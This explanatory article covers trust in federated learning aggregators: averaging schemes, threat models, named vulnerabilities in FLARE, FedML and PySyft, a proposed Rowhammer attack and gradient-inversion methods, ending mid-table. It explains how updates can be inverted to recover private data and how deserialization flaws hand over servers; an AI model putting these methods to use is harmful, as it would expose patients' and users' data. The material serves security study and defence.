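# What goes wrong when federated learning trusts its central server

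## How collaborative training works and what the aggregator is trusted to do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant, or "client" in many papers, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends an update to a central server, the aggregator. The update is either the changed model or the numbers needed to change it. The aggregator combines the updates into a new version of the model and sends it out for another round.

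The term "federated learning" comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on the photos people take and the text they type on their phones. This data is useful for training but too private to copy into a data centre, since it can include passwords. Phone keyboards became the best-known use, first at Google and then at Apple. Federated learning is also useful in medicine, where the total number of patients may be large but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily pool them (Boutros, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, 2026).

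The privacy argument for federated learning is that the raw data stays where it is. But McMahan and colleagues wrote, "Clearly, some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required." How much trust is required depends on what the aggregator does in each round.

### One round from start to finish

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of a training round, which has five steps: selection, broadcast, local training, aggregation and model update. Systems vary, but most still follow this outline, according to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025). *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran these rounds on Android phones and gives figures for the steps.

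A phone checks in with the aggregator when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Tens of thousands of phones may be available in a given time window. The aggregator picks a few hundred and tells the rest to try again later. Between 6% and 10% of the chosen phones drop out, so the aggregator typically invites 30% more than it needs.

Each chosen phone then downloads a checkpoint and a plan. The checkpoint holds the current values of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The plan is in effect a program that contains the computation to run, the criteria for choosing examples from the phone's stored data, and the number of passes to make over them. The phone runs the plan and returns its update, and the aggregator adds up the updates as they arrive. If enough phones report in time, the aggregator changes the shared model; otherwise it abandons the round and starts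 again.

Google's model for predicting the next word on its Gboard keyboard had about 1.4 million weights. Training took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each over five days, and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users.

### How the aggregator combines the updates

McMahan and colleagues defined two schemes. In both, participant $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ total training examples, and $w_t$ denotes the model's weights at the start of round $t$.

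In FedSGD, each participant computes one gradient, $g_k$: a list with one number per weight, which gives the direction in which the model's average error on that participant's data rises fastest. The aggregator takes a weighted average of the gradients and moves the model a small step the other way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

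In FedAvg, each participant takes one or more such steps by itself, starting from $w_t$, and sends the weights it ends up with, $w_{t+1}^k$. The aggregator averages those:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Take a model with only two weights, currently (0.5, 1.0), a learning rate of 0.1, and three participants with 100 examples between them.

| Participant | Examples | Gradient | Weights after one local step |
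|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | (4, −2) | (0.1, 1.2) |
| B | 30 | (1, 0) | (0.4, 1.0) |
| C | 60 | (−1, 3) | (0.6, 0.7) |

Under FedSGD, the first entry of the average gradient is 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.1, and the second is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.6. The new weights are (0.5 − 0.01, 1.0 − 0.16), or (0.49, 0.84). Under FedAvg with one local step, the aggregator instead averages the last column, which gives 0.01 + 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.49 and 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.42 = 0.84. The two methods always give the same result when each participant takes a single step over all of its data.

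They differ once participants take more steps. If C splits its 60 examples into batches of ten and goes through them five times, it takes 30 steps before it reports, most of them from weights that no other participant has reached. The extra local work reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient descent. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that FedAvg is now the most common way of combining updates.

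Averaging weights works because every participant starts from the same model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair. The averaged network performed poorly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either original network. The formula therefore assumes that all participants received the same $w_t$, but it includes no way for them to check this.

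A participant cannot check the sum either. A knows its own gradient and later sees the new model, (0.49, 0.84). If the aggregator had left out B's gradient, the new model would have been about (0.53, 0.77). Without the other participants' gradients, A cannot tell which of the two models is correct.

### Millions of phones or a few hospitals

Avent and colleagues separate two settings, which they call cross-device and cross-silo. The typical figures are theirs.

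| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Up to ten billion phones or other devices | 2 to 100 organisations |
| Taking part in a round | 50 to 5,000 devices | Potentially all of them |
| Identity | No identifiers for individual devices | Each organisation has a name |
| Over a whole training run | A device probably takes part once | An organisation can take part in every round and keep records |

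The difference matters for trust because three hospitals can sign a contract, telephone each other and compare the models they received, while a phone can communicate only with the aggregator. Avent and colleagues point out that phones have no clear way to set up secure channels among themselves without the aggregator's help, and a phone that takes part only once has no earlier model to compare with the one it gets.

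Federated learning among organisations still relies on a central server, though. FLIP, the London AI Centre's training platform, runs the aggregator in a central cloud hub and the training nodes at the participating sites, and users cannot control what happens on the server side, according to its documentation page *Federated Learning Nodes*. Flower, a software framework for building federated learning systems, also connects all of a federation's training nodes through one long-running central component.

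### What the aggregator controls

The aggregator chooses who takes part and can enrol new participants. Its operator has usually decided the model's design. The aggregator sends the model to participants, who are not required to inspect it, and often supplies the training software too. *DataGuard* (2026), a proposal for protecting data inside the chips that do the training, notes that whoever owns the training application on a device can make it send out the private data. The aggregator then receives the updates, computes the result and publishes it. Its operator decides when to stop training and which of several candidate models to use.

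Operators do set rules for themselves. Google's aggregator, as Bonawitz and colleagues described it, accepts a plan only if engineers built it from auditable, peer-reviewed code and it passed tests in simulation. These checks are a real obstacle to a careless engineer or a rogue one acting alone. But the operator runs them on its own machines, so a phone cannot verify that the plan it receives went through them.

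Verification runs mostly in one direction, with the server checking the devices. The same system uses Android's remote attestation, in which a phone proves that its hardware and software are genuine, to keep counterfeit devices out. It gives phones no comparable proof about the aggregator. Five years later, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Federated Learning in Practice* that current systems offer little means of verifying computations on the server, and they listed mutual attestation as a goal for 2025 and after. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) call this a power imbalance and consider it the root cause of the attack they built. They note that a participant who distrusts the aggregator can stay out, but only if the software offers that choice.

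### What "trusted" covers

*Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) describes its aggregator as "fully trusted" and excludes malicious aggregators from its scope. Phrases like this are common and combine at least seven assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

1. It does not pry. An update can give away the data behind it, and gradient inversion is the reconstruction of that data from the update. This assumption is easy to miss: Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users", in a survey whose introduction lists gradient leakage among the known attacks.

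2. It follows the protocol, and in particular it sends out the model that training actually produced. An aggregator that breaks this rule can craft weights that make the returned updates expose far more than they otherwise would. *No More Guessing* (2026), which presents an attack of this type, relies on participants using the parameters they receive without verifying them.

3. It sends everyone the same model. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, sent different versions to different participants within one round. In this way they recovered a single participant's update despite secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum.

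4. It admits only real participants. An aggregator can surround one real participant with fakes, known as Sybil participants, and subtract what the fakes sent. The means exist: Boenisch and colleagues cite a research project in which Google staff placed 189 such devices in Gboard's training alongside real users.

5. It computes correctly. Otherwise the participants may adopt a falsified model. *PRoVeFL* (2026) lists the options open to a malicious server, among them dropping some updates, altering others and returning a wrong result. Defences against poisoning, in which participants send harmful updates, usually run on the aggregator as well, so they fall with this assumption.

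6. It stays available. Avent and colleagues call the central server a potential single point of failure. Google's design copes with crashes by restarting the component that died, which helps against accidents. It does nothing about an aggregator that refuses to run rounds, and then training stops for everybody.

7. It has no exploitable flaw. Every other item on the list describes how the operator's machines behave, and the operator can answer for that only while it controls them. A software bug or a stolen administrator's password can hand the aggregator to an outsider.

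Systems often drop one of these trust assumptions and keep the rest. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) has participants encrypt their updates so that the aggregator can add them up without decrypting them. This protects the updates from a curious aggregator, but the scheme still relies on the aggregator to follow the protocol. By 2024, Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person. Daly and colleagues state that those guarantees depend on the server honestly adding the required noise.

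### Honest-but-curious, malicious, compromised

Security papers distinguish a few kinds of adversarial aggregator. An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) aggregator follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from whatever it receives. *MedHE* (2025), a design for hospitals, assumes that such an aggregator may study every message and use outside data, but does not corrupt the aggregation, break into participants' devices or mount active attacks. A malicious aggregator may depart from the protocol in any way. A compromised aggregator has an honest operator, but an attacker controls all or part of it.

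The boundary between the first two is not very firm, because the protocol leaves so much to the aggregator's discretion. Boenisch and colleagues point out that their attacker uses only valid operations. Like any aggregator, it sets the weights, picks the participants and enrols new ones, but it makes hostile choices.

The usual assumption is still that the aggregator is honest but curious, which the CKKS paper calls standard for work on encrypted aggregation. *VeilFL* (November 2026) relies on two independent aggregators that follow the protocol and never collude, and it excludes malicious aggregators from its threat model. Other recent designs require less trust. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lets the aggregator deviate arbitrarily and relies on auditors to detect it, while *PRoVeFL* uses two or more servers and needs one of them to be honest.

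Daly and colleagues explain in a footnote that the weaker assumption, the honest-but-curious model, is about an attacker's access. The attacker can store and analyse everything the server receives but cannot change what the server executes, for instance by deploying new code. The assumption can seem reasonable when the operator is a hospital network or a large company with a reputation to protect, but that reasoning concerns the operator's motives, not an attacker's access.

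An intruder who copies the memory of a running aggregator fits that description. Bonawitz and colleagues planned for such an intruder. Their system writes no individual updates to disk, so there are no logs to steal, and secure aggregation can keep the updates encrypted even in memory. If the same intruder gains the right to deploy code, the aggregator can begin to send altered weights or admit fake participants. That makes it fully malicious, although its operator's intentions have not changed. Participants would still see the usual address and a valid certificate. Avent and colleagues define both kinds of server adversary as having root control of the machine, "either by design or by compromising the device", so the two differ only in whether they tamper with training.

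An intruder may not need to control the whole server. In Google's design, Selectors accept or turn away phones, Aggregators add up the updates of one group, and Coordinators schedule the tasks. Control of a Selector alone would give an attacker influence over who takes part. The attacker could also be an insider. Boenisch and colleagues cite research showing that two or three employees can generally approve a change to a company's code, so a few colluding staff could make an aggregator malicious without the company's knowledge. The researchers assume an attacker that misbehaves in only a few rounds and runs the others properly, so the operator still gets a useful model and has little reason to look for an intrusion.

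## How outsiders and participants can take over an aggregator

An aggregator runs on a server, and attackers can break into it as they would any other server. For example, they can exploit a bug in the code that handles incoming messages or interfere with the server's memory chips. The message-handling code is especially exposed in federated learning because an aggregator has to accept large, complicated messages from many machines that its operator does not control. The main software frameworks have had several serious flaws in that code since 2022.

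### Ordinary software on ordinary hardware

NVIDIA FLARE is an open-source framework for federated learning among organisations such as hospitals and banks. NVIDIA's *Security FAQ* lists a Linux machine with 8 GB of memory as the minimum for running it, and recommends a graphics processor for training deep models faster. In a FedAvg project, the aggregator stores the final model on a local disk or volume.

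To join a project, an organisation needs a startup kit, which contains the software and the certificates that prove its identity. The administrator can generate the kits and send them by email or file transfer, or use FLARE's web dashboard to invite organisations and let them enter their own details. Anyone who controls the certificates or the dashboard can influence who counts as a participant, even though neither appears in the FedAvg formula.

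In its security documentation for FLARE, NVIDIA assumes that every server and participant machine is physically secure, and leaves firewalls and data storage to each site's IT staff. FLARE protects connections with TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic. TLS stops third parties from reading or altering messages in transit, but it does not stop a malicious message from a sender with a valid certificate.

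### How a message can run code

A participant's computer holds its update in memory as a structured object. To send the update, the software converts the object into a string of bytes (serialization). The aggregator then rebuilds the object from the bytes (deserialization).

If the message format can express only numbers and lists of numbers, a hostile message can at worst contain bad numbers. Many formats also let the sender name the type of object to build, and the receiving program finds the code for that type, loads it and runs it. In an unsafe deserialization attack, the program accepts any name, so the sender can pick a type whose code does something harmful, and that code runs with the aggregator's permissions.

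The harm happens while the aggregator is unpacking the message. Defences against poisoning examine the values in an update, so they run only after unpacking, as do differential privacy and averaging. An attacker who uses this route needs no knowledge of machine learning.

Python, the language of most machine-learning software, has a built-in serialization format called Pickle, which handles most objects automatically and is a well-known source of such flaws. FLARE originally used Pickle, but NVIDIA later replaced it with its own system, FOBS. NVIDIA's *Message Serialization* describes FOBS as giving up convenience for security. FOBS breaks each object into simple parts such as numbers, strings and lists. With some exceptions, programmers must register a routine for each type of object they want to send, and FOBS rejects objects that have none.

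### The FLARE flaws of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in FLARE, one of them in FOBS. Version 2.7.2 fixes all three, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software flaws, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

The most severe flaw, rated 9.8, is in the dashboard. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) classifies it as an authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. In this type of flaw, the software looks up a record using an identifier in the request but fails to check that the sender has a right to that record. An attacker needs network access to the dashboard but no account, and could do several kinds of damage, including gaining higher privileges, altering or stealing data, running code and causing an outage. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged that attackers could automate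 the attack. The dashboard does not combine updates, but it manages the project's users, so an attacker with administrator rights there could presumably admit fake participants.

The FOBS flaw matters most for the aggregator. FOBS read the name of a type from the incoming message and loaded the matching code without checking the name. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2* says that "authenticated participants" could run any Python code on the aggregation server. The fix adds a list of permitted types. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8, lower than the dashboard flaw's only because the attacker needs an account with basic privileges.

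Every participant in federated learning has the required account, so the requirement is less of a barrier than it would be in most software. Even if forty hospitals train a model together and none is malicious, an intruder who breaks into the least protected one can use its credentials to attack the aggregator, which receives updates from the other thirty-nine.

The third flaw is a path traversal, in which a file request can contain a path that leads outside the folder the requester is allowed to use. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) scores it 6.5 and lists information disclosure as the result. stack.watch's *NVIDIA Flare SDK Improper Input Validation Path Traversal (CVE-2026-24204)* (2026) adds that the attacker needs a basic account and can read data but not change it.

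An operator could easily have missed how urgent the upgrade was. NVIDIA's release notes for 2.7.2 are mostly about memory use, timeouts and large models. The deserialization and path traversal fixes appear near the end of a long list of bug fixes, and the dashboard flaw does not appear at all, although GitLab's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) lists 2.7.2 as the version that fixes it. Participants depend on the operator to install the new version, because upgrading their own copies does not repair the server.

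### FedML and PySyft

FedML, another open-source framework, also has an unsafe deserialization flaw, CVE-2026-5536. The flaw is in the component that receives messages over the network and affects versions up to 0.8.9. An attacker can exploit it remotely without an account. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) reports that the vendor did not respond to an early warning, and it lists no fix or workaround. OSV's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026), last updated in late July, lists no fixed version either. Until one appears, an operator can reduce the risk by restricting which machines can reach the server, but the participants' machines must still be able to connect.

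FedML's flaw scores 6.9 on the newest version of the severity scale and 7.3 on the previous one. Both are well below the FOBS flaw's 8.8, although FedML's flaw can be exploited without an account and has no fix. The scores differ because VulDB, which catalogued the FedML flaw, rated the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while NVIDIA rated all three as high for its own flaw. OpenCVE nonetheless summarises the impact on FedML as remote code execution, so the scores are a poor guide to which aggregator is in more danger.

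PySyft, a library for analysing private data remotely, is designed to run other people's code. Users submit Python functions, and the server runs them once someone approves them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31220 Detail* (2026), versions up to 0.9.5 do not check the submitted code for dangerous operations, such as opening files, and run approved code inside the server's own process without isolating it. A user with low privileges can therefore gain full control of the server if the reviewer fails to notice malicious code.

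OSV's *GHSA-cfpg-c974-jfhq* (2026) scores this flaw 9.8 on the basis that an attacker needs no privileges, but according to the description, the attack requires both an account and an approval. A later record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-546* (2026), repeats the score and still lists no fixed version as of July 2026.

### The same mistake since 2022

FLARE had three similar flaws in 2022, all with a severity score of 9.8, and an attacker needed no account to exploit them. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) reports the first, which was that FLARE sent the credentials of the certificate authority, which issues the participants' certificates, in Pickle format. The second was in how FLARE loaded configuration files written in YAML, a text format. According to Vulners, it used a loading function that did not restrict which objects a file could make it create, although a safe version existed. The third, described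 in OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), was another use of Pickle on untrusted data.

NVIDIA then switched the traffic between server and participants from Pickle to FOBS, a change that NVIDIA's *Serialization* attributes to security concerns. This removed the most dangerous format, but unsafe deserialization remained a problem. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0* lists two more fixes for it, one of which limited the types that FOBS registers automatically, and the flaw of April 2026 was also in FOBS. *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0*, for a later release, mentions safer deserialization and further hardening of the dashboard but names no CVE. The April bulletin appears to be NVIDIA's latest security advisory for FLARE.

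The mistake keeps returning because developers want to send more than numbers. A federated learning framework also exchanges settings, status reports and researchers' custom objects, and each added type adds ways for a message to affect the receiver. Weights are easier to send safely. FLARE 2.7.2 sends PyTorch models in safetensors, a format that avoids Pickle's vulnerabilities, but the rest of the traffic still goes through a system that builds objects.

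| Flaw and severity | Access an attacker needs | What the attacker can gain | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE dashboard, CVE-2026-24178 (9.8) | Network access, no account | Higher privileges, data theft or tampering, code execution, outage | Version 2.7.2 | None (April 2026) |
| FLARE messages, CVE-2026-24186 (8.8) | A participant's account | Code execution on the aggregator | Version 2.7.2 | None (April 2026) |
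| FLARE file requests, CVE-2026-24204 (6.5) | A basic account | Reading files outside the permitted folder | Version 2.7.2 | None (April 2026) |
| FedML messages, CVE-2026-5536 (6.9) | Network access, no account | Code execution | None listed (July 2026) | None (April 2026) |
| PySyft submitted code, CVE-2026-31220 (9.8) | A basic account, and approval of the code | Full control of the server | None listed (July 2026) | None reported |
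| FLARE certificate credentials, CVE-2022-31604 (9.8) | Network access, no account | Code execution, outage | Version 2.1.2 | None reported |
| FLARE configuration files, 2022 (9.8) | Network access, no account | Code execution, outage | Version 2.1.2 | None reported |
| FLARE use of Pickle, CVE-2022-34668 (9.8) | Network access, no account | Code execution, outage | Version 2.1.4 | Exploit code exists; no attack reported |

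Some attackers aim only to stop training. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-695* (2026) describes an older flaw in FLARE's administration interface that let an unauthorised attacker use up the server's resources until it became unavailable. Version 2.0.16 fixed the flaw.

### No reported attacks so far

None of these records reports an attack on a running federation. When the three FLARE flaws of 2026 were disclosed, CISA listed their exploitation as "none"; Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) reproduces the entry for the path traversal flaw. That flaw also has an estimated 0.04% chance of exploitation within 30 days, on a standard forecasting scale. The strongest sign of attackers' interest is in the old Pickle flaw. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting nvflare package, versions [,2.1.4)* (2022) rates its exploit maturity as "Mature", which Snyk uses for flaws with published, easily used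 exploit code. Such code makes an attack easier but is not evidence that one took place.

CISA dated its FLARE assessments one day after the disclosure, which left little time for attacks to happen or for anyone to notice them. Federations are also few and mostly private, so an intrusion might never reach a public database. Attackers have exploited MLflow, which teams use to track machine-learning experiments and models. It runs on similar servers, though it is not a federated learning framework. CISA added an MLflow flaw to its list of vulnerabilities with known exploitation on 19 August 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026).

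### Disturbing the aggregator's memory through a microphone

*Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack on the aggregator's hardware, which updating the software would not stop. The attacker has no account and never contacts the aggregator. Instead, the attacker plays faint sounds near a participant's microphone or places a pattern in view of its camera.

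Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM, the main memory of most computers. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. To read or write data, the computer activates a whole row, which slightly disturbs the charges in the rows beside it. The memory restores all charges at regular intervals, typically every 64 milliseconds. If the computer activates one row enough times within that interval, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, even though no program has written to it.

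Attackers usually need to run software on the victim's machine to cause this. Yuan and colleagues aim to cause it through the participants' updates instead. To save bandwidth, many systems have each participant send only the largest entries of its gradient, for example the top 0.1%. If the disturbed input makes the same entries the largest every time, the aggregator keeps writing to the same places in memory. Three common optimisations make this easier: the server keeps the model at a fixed physical location, stores it in large continuous blocks, and lets the network hardware write to memory directly. Direct writing bypasses the processor's caches, which would otherwise absorb much of the repeated access.

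The researchers tested the two halves of this idea separately. First, they simulated federations of 20 to 50 participants training one of four small models, three for speech recognition and one for classifying images. A reinforcement learning agent generated the disturbances, observed the participants' updates, and learned which disturbances made the updates repeat. The repeat rate, which is the share of the weights in one update that also appear in the next, ranged from 53.7% to 76.0% over eight combinations of model and update size. The paper's headline figure of around 70% is close to the 68% average for updates containing 0.1% of the weights. The average for updates half that size is 58%. The results table does not give a rate for undisturbed participants, whose largest entries may also repeat, so it does not show how much the disturbances contributed.

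Second, the researchers measured how many activations it takes to flip bits in one real module of DDR4, a current type of DRAM, using a test bench that sends commands straight to the memory. The threshold was between 115,000 and 265,000 activations, depending on the data in the rows and on whether the bench activated one neighbouring row or both.

A formula connects the two halves:

$$H_{\max} = \frac{BW \cdot \Delta t}{S}, \qquad E[A] = RUR \cdot H_{\max}$$

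$BW$ is the memory's bandwidth, $\Delta t$ is the time between refreshes, and $S$ is the size of one sparse update in bytes. $H_{\max}$ is therefore the largest number of updates that could pass through the memory between refreshes. Multiplying it by the repeat rate, $RUR$, gives $E[A]$, the expected number of activations of the target row.

The image classifier, MobileNetV3, has 2.9 million weights of one byte each, so a 0.1% update takes up 2,900 bytes. The module can transfer about 1.2 gigabytes (in binary units) in 64 milliseconds, enough for 444,000 such updates. With a repeat rate of 63.3%, the formula gives 281,000 activations, which is above the 240,000 that the researchers use as the average threshold for activating a single neighbouring row. The other three models stay below that threshold at this update size. With 0.05% updates, more of which fit in the same time, three of the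 four models exceed it.

These numbers are very favourable to the attacker. The server would have to process about seven million updates per second to fit 444,000 into 64 milliseconds, but the largest simulated federation had only 50 participants, and a single round of Google's Gboard training took minutes. Yuan and colleagues say that $H_{\max}$ is an upper bound that ignores software and network overhead, and that comparing it with the threshold tests whether a flip is feasible but doesn't guarantee one.

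The figure of 444,000 also fits only if the positions of the weights take up no space, although a sparse update has to include each weight's position as well as its value, and the paper's definition of $S$ covers both. With a four-byte position for each one-byte value, the update would be five times as large, and the estimate would drop from 281,000 to about 56,000, below every measured threshold. Modern DDR4 memory also refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early. Attackers can overwhelm this protection by activating decoy rows as well, but the experiments do not show that disturbed updates would activate rows in the right pattern.

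The study measured bit flips only on a test bench, in response to direct commands, and did not induce any on a running federated system. Its abstract nevertheless describes the repeat rate as "effectively inducing bit flips on server DRAM".

Even a working version would give the attacker little control, because they cannot choose which row changes. The result could be a damaged model, a crash or nothing noticeable. The agent also relied on the participants' updates, which an outsider normally cannot see. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend filtering suspicious inputs, using more resistant memory, and checking how each optimisation affects security before deploying it. For now, the attack is a reason to include hardware in the threat model, but the message-handling flaws are by far the more practical way to take over an aggregator.

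### What an intruder gains

Someone who can run code on the aggregator can do anything its operator can, including reading updates and falsifying the model, so most of the assumptions behind calling the server "trusted" fail at once.

How much an intruder finds at first depends on how the operator has set up the server. Google's design keeps individual updates off the disk, but FLARE 2.8.0 has an option that saves memory by writing each participant's update to a temporary file and reading it back when the aggregator combines them. With this option on, an intruder who can read the disk but not run code could still collect individual updates. FLARE 2.8.0 can also stream participants' training logs to the server while a job runs.

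Attackers can also steal participants' identities. In FLARE's centralised setup, the project administrator generates the participants' private keys and distributes them, so anyone who copies the keys from the administrator's machine can impersonate every organisation in the project. Version 2.8.0 adds a method in which each participant creates its own private key and never shares it. An intruder who takes over the certificate authority could still approve fake participants.

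Participants still have some protection. According to NVIDIA's security overview, each site sets its own rules about which jobs may run, and the aggregator cannot override them. A hospital can also require FLARE to add noise to every update it sends, whatever the job's settings. An intruder therefore cannot simply order a well-configured hospital to send its patient records. NVIDIA's conclusion that "no single point of compromise can affect the entire system" is reasonable for the sites' raw data but does not hold for the model, because in a FedAvg project every participant receives the model from the same aggregator.

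FLARE can also run the aggregator in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest which code is running. This helps against a dishonest administrator, but it would not have stopped a participant from exploiting the FOBS flaw, because the vulnerable code was NVIDIA's genuine release and would have passed attestation.

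## What an aggregator can learn by reading updates

An honest-but-curious aggregator can read updates without breaking in or altering the model. It already has the weights it sent out, the model's design and usually the training settings, and it receives new updates every round. Even when participants return weights, as in FedAvg, the aggregator can calculate the gradient of a single local step by subtracting the returned weights from the original ones and dividing by the learning rate. In the earlier example, participant A started from (0.5, 1.0) and returned (0.1, 1.2), so with a learning rate of 0.1 its gradient was (4, −2).

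In the easiest case, gradient inversion takes one division.

### Dividing one gradient by another

Many neural networks contain linear layers, also called fully connected layers. Each neuron in such a layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more number, the bias:

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

Training needs to know how the error $L$ changes with each weight and with the bias. Raising the bias by a small amount raises $z$ by the same amount. Raising a weight by a small amount raises $z$ by that amount times the matching input. The two gradients are therefore

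$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, x$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels the unknown factor $\partial L / \partial z$ and leaves $x$, the input.

Suppose a participant trains on one record with the values (0.2, 0.7), and the bias gradient is −0.5. The weight gradient is −0.5 × (0.2, 0.7) = (−0.1, −0.35). The participant sends both gradients, and the aggregator divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover (0.2, 0.7). The aggregator does not need to know the record's label or how wrong the model's prediction was.

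The division fails if the bias gradient is zero. This is common because many networks pass $z$ through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a record that makes $z$ negative adds nothing to that neuron's gradients. Also, $x$ is the record itself only if the layer comes first in the network. In a later layer, $x$ is what earlier layers computed from the record.

A second record makes the problem harder. Suppose the participant also trains on (0.9, 0.1), for which the bias gradient is −0.25.

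| Record | Bias gradient | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7) | −0.5 | (−0.1, −0.35) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | −0.25 | (−0.225, −0.025) |
| Sum | −0.75 | (−0.325, −0.375) |

The aggregator sees only the bottom row, or half of each value if the participant averages, which does not affect the ratio. Division now gives (0.433, 0.5), a weighted mean of the two records, with two thirds of the weight on the first and one third on the second. In general, as *No More Guessing* sets out, each record's weight is its bias gradient divided by the sum of all the records' bias gradients. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative. If the second bias gradient were +0.25, the ratio would be (−0.5, 1.3), and both coordinates would fall outside the range between the two records' values.

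A layer has many neurons, and each one mixes the records in a batch in different proportions. If a ReLU neuron responds to only one record, the aggregator can still recover that record exactly. A malicious aggregator can alter the weights to make this happen often, but an honest-but-curious one must rely on the neurons that training produces.

### Searching for data that fits the update

Most passive attacks use a search instead, which works for any kind of layer. The attacker starts with a guess, such as an image of random noise, and computes the gradient that a participant would have sent if it had trained on that image. The attacker then compares this gradient with the real one, $g^*$, changes the pixels slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats the process thousands of times. The goal is to find

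$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; d\big(g(x),\, g^*\big) + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient for the guess $x$, $d$ measures the distance between two gradients, and $R$ is an optional penalty for implausible data. Attackers also don't know the label, but they can usually infer it from the gradient before the search begins.

Zhu and colleagues introduced this attack in 2019. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, trace how the objective has changed since. Zhu's version used the ordinary straight-line distance between the gradients and no penalty. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues replaced the distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of the gradients and ignores their lengths, and added a total-variation penalty:

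$$1 - \frac{\langle g(x), g^* \rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert \, \lVert g^*\rVert} + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so penalising it favours smooth images over noise. These changes extended the attack from LeNet, a small early image network, to the deeper ResNet family and to higher-resolution images. Later attacks added more penalties, but most still match gradients in this way.

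The search can fail even when the gradients match perfectly. In the two-record example, a batch with two copies of (0.433, 0.5) would produce the same sums if their bias gradients added up to −0.75, so the aggregator cannot tell from this neuron's gradients which batch is real. Gradients from other neurons can rule out some batches, but each extra record adds unknowns.

### How well the search works on images

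Guo and colleagues ran Geiping's attack on 64 images from each of several datasets, mostly with the classifier ResNet-18. Larger batches, higher resolution and deeper networks all weakened the attack. It did worse on a single image with ResNet-50 than on a batch of 64 with ResNet-18. It also did worse on trained models than untrained ones, because a trained model gives similar gradients for different images.

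Batches in which several images share a label were also harder to invert. For batches of four small images, the average similarity between the reconstructed and original images (measured by SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) fell from 0.74 when all the labels differed to 0.41 when all four images shared a label. Early demonstrations often used tiny batches and untrained models, so they overstate the risk for a model late in its training.

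Guo and colleagues also conclude that FedAvg resists the attack by itself, since the aggregator sees only the combined result of many local steps. Their results support this when the attacker treated the whole change in weights as one gradient, which gave an SSIM between 0.13 and 0.23. But SSIM rose to between 0.30 and 0.53 when the attacker knew the participant's settings and simulated its local training. The second case is closer to practice, because the aggregator often chooses those settings, as Google's does. Extra passes did not help the participant much. With batches of 16, SSIM was 0.51 after one pass and 0.53 after five.

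Some attacks use a generative model to produce realistic images and search for one that fits the gradient. Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise in one such attack and still got plausible images of the right kind of object, because the generator and the label had supplied the picture. Two other generator-based attacks did recover pixels, but one worked only on networks with sigmoid activations, which few current models use, and the other needed a dataset similar to the participant's.

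*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) makes the strongest case that image inversion is impractical. The researchers gave the attacker nearly every advantage. In most tests, the update came from one image and one local step, the attacker knew the label, and they picked images that seemed vulnerable. They also reran failed attacks with many different settings.

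| Model | Conditions | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | One ImageNet image | Coarse shapes and colours |
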